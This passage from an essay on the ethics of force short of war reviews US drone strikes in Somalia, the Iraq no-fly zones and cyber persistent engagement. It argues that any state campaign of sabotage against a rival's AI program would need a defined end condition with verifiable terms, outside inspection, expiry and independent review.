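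Thibault argues that judging each strike separately hides the pattern. He quotes Shawn Kaplan, who thinks limited force has already escalated into a "prolonged and apparently unending cycle" of small-scale violence. The probability-of-escalation test does not rule out such a cycle, because a government that merely repeats last year's level of violence can pass the test every year.

The last step in the critics' argument is that other states will copy the practice. Amnesty International warned in 2013 that American drone policy set a dangerous precedent, and the number of states with armed drones has grown since then. But it is hard to tell whether these states are following the American example or would have used force anyway. Turkey uses drones against Kurdish militants in northern Iraq, and it was bombing them there with jets long before it had drones.

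### Does the theory serve powerful states?

Thibault also asks whether *jus ad vim* comforts powerful states by reducing what they have to prove. The danger in these conflicts is nearly all on one side. For example, villagers in Yemen have no way to strike back at Virginia if Americans strike their village.

Enemark points out that American drones have flown over many of the places that European empires once policed from the air. In the 1920s the British used aircraft to keep order in Iraq and on the frontier of what is now Pakistan, mainly because it seemed cheaper than sending troops. Enemark calls the American strikes "quasi-imperialistic" because the United States dominates people from above but avoids the duties of an occupier, such as keeping the public safe and providing basic services. He doesn't think the United States is running an empire there, since it neither governs the people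 under its drones nor takes their resources.

Enemark objects that advocates of *jus ad vim* distinguish "limited" force from war only by its size and have never explained where the line falls. A campaign that seems small to the state carrying it out may seem like a war to the people living under it. If Yemen's government sent a drone to kill a suspected enemy in a Virginia suburb, for example, few Americans would call it force short of war.

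The unfairness arises partly because only some states have drones and vetoes, which no moral theory caused. Brunstetter developed his theory partly in response to what he saw as Obama's abuses of limited force, and many American strikes would fail his tests if they were applied evenly. But some of the tests favor strong states. An attack on a weak state passes the escalation test more easily because the state has less ability to escalate, and five governments can veto any Security Council action against themselves.

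With AI, the complaint would come from different countries. The United States and China can both retaliate, so each has reason to hesitate before attacking the other. A data center in Malaysia or the Gulf that trains models for one of them is a safer target for the other. The two superpowers could then enforce limits on smaller countries' territory that those countries had no part in setting.

### Twenty years of strikes in Somalia

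The American campaign in Somalia shows how much the use of limited force depends on the rules. The first three rows of the table come from New America's *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like*. The last two come from the antiwar journalist Dave DeCamp, who reports the military's count for 2026.

| Period | US strikes in Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, two terms | 48 | 6 |
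| Trump, first term | 219 | 55 |
| Biden | 51 | 13 |
| 2025 | 124 | 124 |
| January to November 2026 | At least 104 | About 113 at that rate |

In 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes in Somalia, moved approval away from the White House and required less certainty about civilian casualties, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. *The Largest and Bloodiest U.S. Battlefield in 2025?* (Forever Wars, 2025) counts 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. On the day President Biden took office, his national security adviser returned approval to the White House, and the average number of strikes per year fell by more than three quarters.

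Trump lifted the restrictions again after he returned to office. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) cites New America's finding that the US carried out more strikes in Somalia in 2025 than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counts nearly two hundred militants killed in those strikes. Yet al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate that most of the earlier strikes targeted, still holds territory.

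Strikes fell under Biden, and the CIA's signature strikes in Pakistan seemed to have stopped by 2021. Both are evidence against the idea that limited force perpetuates itself whatever anyone does. But Biden's rules were only a policy, which the next president could drop. The drones and bases were still there, and the number of strikes later rose ninefold without a new war.

Africa Command, which runs the campaign in Somalia, stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Outsiders can therefore no longer check whether the strikes are proportionate. In December 2025, a reporter asked why American forces were still in Somalia after about a hundred strikes that year. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied that this was a "forever war" and called the campaign "narrowly scoped" (*US War Department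 Claims It's Not Waging a 'Forever War' in Somalia*), but a campaign with narrow targets can still continue indefinitely.

The United States has also used force against new enemies and in new places. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Dudziak notes that Obama's lawyers later applied this law to the Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001. In September 2025 American forces began striking boats in the Caribbean, and in January 2026 they raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Somalia as the "proof of concept" for low-visibility warfare that the United States can use elsewhere.

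*Jus ad vim* can't have started the American drone killings. A drone killed suspects in Yemen in 2002, four years before Walzer published the term and eleven years before Brunstetter and Braun worked out its tests. Officials also had their own justification. In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that a state acting in lawful self-defense may kill without legal process even when it isn't in an armed conflict. Enemark sees this as an attempt to invent a third kind of legitimate violence, between war and law enforcement. The government thus claimed the permissions of a theory of limited force without accepting its restrictions.

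Recently officials have hardly needed a theory to justify using force. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer writing for the Center for International Policy, argues that earlier administrations tried hard to present their uses of force as legal, whereas the current one has openly stopped trying. The numbers in Somalia rose and fell with presidents' orders, though the critics could still say that philosophers make such practices respectable.

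### Twelve years over Iraq

The no-fly zones over Iraq also came before the theory, and they ended only because the United States invaded. Days before the invasion, Walzer wrote in the *New York Times* that the way to avoid a big war was "to intensify the little war" that the United States was already fighting. This was surely better advice than invading, but it also shows the weakness of containment, since after twelve years he was still recommending more of it.

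The governments flying the patrols never set terms for stopping them. The trade embargo on Iraq did have such terms, at least on paper. In April 1991 the Security Council resolved that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons, which inspectors would check. But in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that compliance on weapons should be enough to lift sanctions. The following year Congress made support for Saddam Hussein's removal official policy.

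Saddam's government then had much less reason to cooperate, since disarming would not have ended the pressure. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had concealed and lied about so much that outsiders had good reason to doubt its claims. Even so, the coercion continued for years after Iraq had met one of the main demands, partly because the strongest coercing power wanted something else.

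### Persistent engagement

Drone campaigns gradually became permanent, but in 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine that assumes constant conflict from the start. The doctrine, persistent engagement, draws on the work of Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who argued that deterrence fails in cyberspace because networks keep rivals in constant contact. In their view, a state that waits for one serious attack will lose a little every day through thefts and intrusions, none serious enough to justify a war. Under the doctrine, American operators should therefore work continuously in foreign networks and disrupt hackers at the source, which the Pentagon calls "defending forward".

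In the same year, President Trump made it easier to approve offensive cyber operations. Around the November 2018 elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

Defenders of the doctrine can argue that it needs no end date, just as policing doesn't, and most people aren't troubled by permanent police forces. But police must obey the law themselves, courts review what they do, and they are supposed to serve the community they patrol. A military command that breaks into foreign networks for its own country's benefit meets none of these conditions abroad.

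Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to settle into an "agreed competition" in which they tacitly stay below armed conflict. Jason Healey, a cyber conflict researcher at Columbia University, warns that persistent engagement may instead make rivals more aggressive, since each side tends to see its own operations as a response to the other's. Max Smeets, a political scientist, is concerned about allies. In 2016 American operators deleted Islamic State material from a server in Germany without asking for the German government's consent.

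So far they have been right that this competition stays below war, but there is little sign that it is fading. Since 2023 the American government has accused Chinese state hackers of infiltrating power and water systems and of spying through American telephone companies. Nobody knows whether the hackers would have done more without persistent engagement, but critics of limited force predicted this kind of low-level conflict with no end in sight.

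Of the three cases, persistent engagement is the best evidence that theory can loosen restraint. Harknett had been a scholar in residence at Cyber Command, and the official strategy adopted much of his and Fischerkeller's thinking. But their theory is about strategy and has no tests of just cause or last resort. The case shows that officials will listen to scholars who tell them restraint is failing, but not whether they would listen as readily to Brunstetter, who tells them to do less.

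### The replies

Brunstetter's maxims would rule out much of what happened in Somalia. Maximal restraint includes pausing "at the first feasible moment" once a state has achieved its limited aims. But one of those aims is containment, which Brunstetter describes as a "stable status quo", and a state may have to keep using force to maintain it. Thibault reports that Brunstetter sees a risk of recurrence when a state uses limited force in self-defense, because the state usually isn't seeking a solution to the conflict.

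The presumption against escalation does not guard against force that continues without growing. Thibault therefore suggests that Brunstetter's theory needs a similar maxim against protracted force, and nothing in the theory rules one out. A government would then have to justify the fortieth strike as part of a campaign of forty, and explain why the first thirty-nine had not been enough.

Christian Braun tries to reconcile Brunstetter with Moyn. He accepts that limited force can serve justice, but wants states to work much harder before and after conflicts so that they need it less often. His examples include mediation, demobilizing fighters, building infrastructure, reconciliation and protecting human rights. In his 2013 speech, Obama warned that a perpetual war fought with drones or special forces would "prove self-defeating", and said that this war, like all wars, had to end.

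The strikes continued under Obama and his successors, which suggests how easily governments can use the force Braun's proposal allows without pursuing the reconciliation it calls for. A president can order a strike at once, while reconciliation takes years, costs more and depends on other people. Braun's proposal would restrain governments better if it made reconciliation a condition of using force again. A government that had not begun the mediation or reconstruction it promised would then lose its justification for the next strike.

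Brunstetter also argues that limited force is so common that it would be worse to have no moral theory of it. But we can still judge these acts if we reject limited force as a separate moral category. Frowe judges them by the ordinary tests for war. Enemark starts from the right to life and judges drone campaigns more harshly than Brunstetter does.

A stronger reply is that without limited force, states would go to war more often. That depends on what a government would otherwise have done. Bombing radar sites in Iraq was much better than invading, if invading was the real alternative. In Somalia, the alternative to another hundred airstrikes is probably fewer airstrikes or more help for the Somali army, since hardly anyone in Washington proposes an invasion. A looser test for using limited force makes it more likely to replace a war, which saves lives, but also more likely to replace restraint,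 which leads to more deaths.

Moyn calls reducing suffering a "noble imperative" and does not want to go back to more brutal wars. He asks only that people who care how a war is fought also keep trying to prevent or stop it.

### Sabotage with no natural end

A campaign against AI programs would be even harder to finish than one against a militia, which can surrender or sign a peace agreement. Thousands of engineers know how to train advanced models, the methods are in published papers, and factories keep making chips.

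The state whose agents ruined 20,000 chips delayed a rival laboratory by four months. Holding the laboratory where it is for ten years would take about three such operations a year, or thirty in all. If each carries an independent 2 percent risk of war, each would pass the escalation test, but the risk for the whole campaign would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent.

The risk per operation would probably not stay at 2 percent. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side will strengthen its defenses, perhaps until no methods work. A saboteur who runs out of covert methods has to stop or use overt ones, such as missiles.

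The number of targets would also grow. According to Egan, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, in five years it would take 100,000 ÷ 2^(60/8), or about 550 of the same chips. Saboteurs who began with a few enormous data centers would end up watching universities, hospitals and small companies worldwide. The trend may not last that long, but even a slower decline would add targets.

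Covert sabotage also meets less resistance than drone strikes do, because voters can't grow tired of a campaign they don't know about. A drone strike leaves bodies and a crater that journalists can visit, but most people would never hear about ruined chips, and the laboratory might not want to admit the loss.

An inspected agreement would not bring a quick end either. Barnett and Scher think a halt to frontier AI might have to last for decades while researchers learn how to make such systems safe. But under an agreement, states would use sabotage only against states that cheated, and would otherwise repeat inspections they had all consented to. Thirty such inspections would be burdensome, but would not create a cumulative 45 percent chance of war.

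Barnett and Scher focus on "breakout time", the time a state would need to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI. Stability depends on rivals being able to detect a breakout and respond before it is complete. An agreement can help with both. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They could also allow surveillance flights, as the Open Skies treaty did, and ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines, where sabotage gives developers a reason to build them.

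Sabotage has one clear advantage over an agreement, because a state can start it without anyone's consent. An agreement might take years to negotiate, and a government might cheat or refuse to sign. Cheaper training would also make inspection harder, since inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and checking smaller sites. Barnett and Scher hope that a period of mutual threats could turn into an agreement, because rivals who already watch each other have part of an inspection system. That can happen only if the threatened state knows what it could do to make the threats stop.

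### What an end condition would contain

An end condition is a set of terms that determines when the campaign will stop, fixed before the first operation and known to both the attacker and the target.

Avoiding permanent conflict starts with a demand the rival can meet. "Stop threatening us" is useless because only the attacker can say when it feels safe. "Hold no training run above this size, and let inspectors count the chips at these three sites" is something a government could do by a set date. The attacker would have to accept the same limit at home, or the rival would reasonably conclude that the real demand was to stay behind. The attacker must also tell the rival its demand, at least in private, because the rival cannot learn the terms from secret sabotage.

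Somebody then has to verify compliance, and Iraq shows why the attacker should not be the only judge. The attacker should commit in advance to stopping if inspectors from outside both countries find that the rival has complied, even if the attacker has other complaints by then. It could also offer a reward, such as selling the rival chips for civilian use.

Permission to use force short of war should expire unless it is renewed. The 1991 embargo on Iraq had no expiry date, so lifting it took a new Security Council decision, which any permanent member could block. The legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto". The 2001 US law authorizing military force, which presidents have used against one group after another, has no expiry date either. An order to sabotage an AI program could lapse after a year or after two operations, whichever came first. Without the cap on operations, an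 agency could fit a whole campaign into the year.

Before anyone renewed the order, people who had not planned the operations should review the whole campaign. They would need the kind of figures that Africa Command no longer publishes for Somalia: the number of operations, what each one damaged and whom it hurt. They would add up the risk of war across the operations, check whether the rival had moved its work out of sight, and ask what the two governments had done with the delay. If the governments had not used the first four months to negotiate, another four would be hard to justify.

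A rival that knows the sabotage has a deadline may simply wait for it to pass. The attacker can reduce this problem by keeping the option to renew the sabotage on fresh evidence, so that the rival can't count on it ending by itself. Even then, a campaign with a deadline puts less pressure on the rival's leaders than one without. But if they believe a campaign with no deadline will continue whatever they do, they have no reason to give in.
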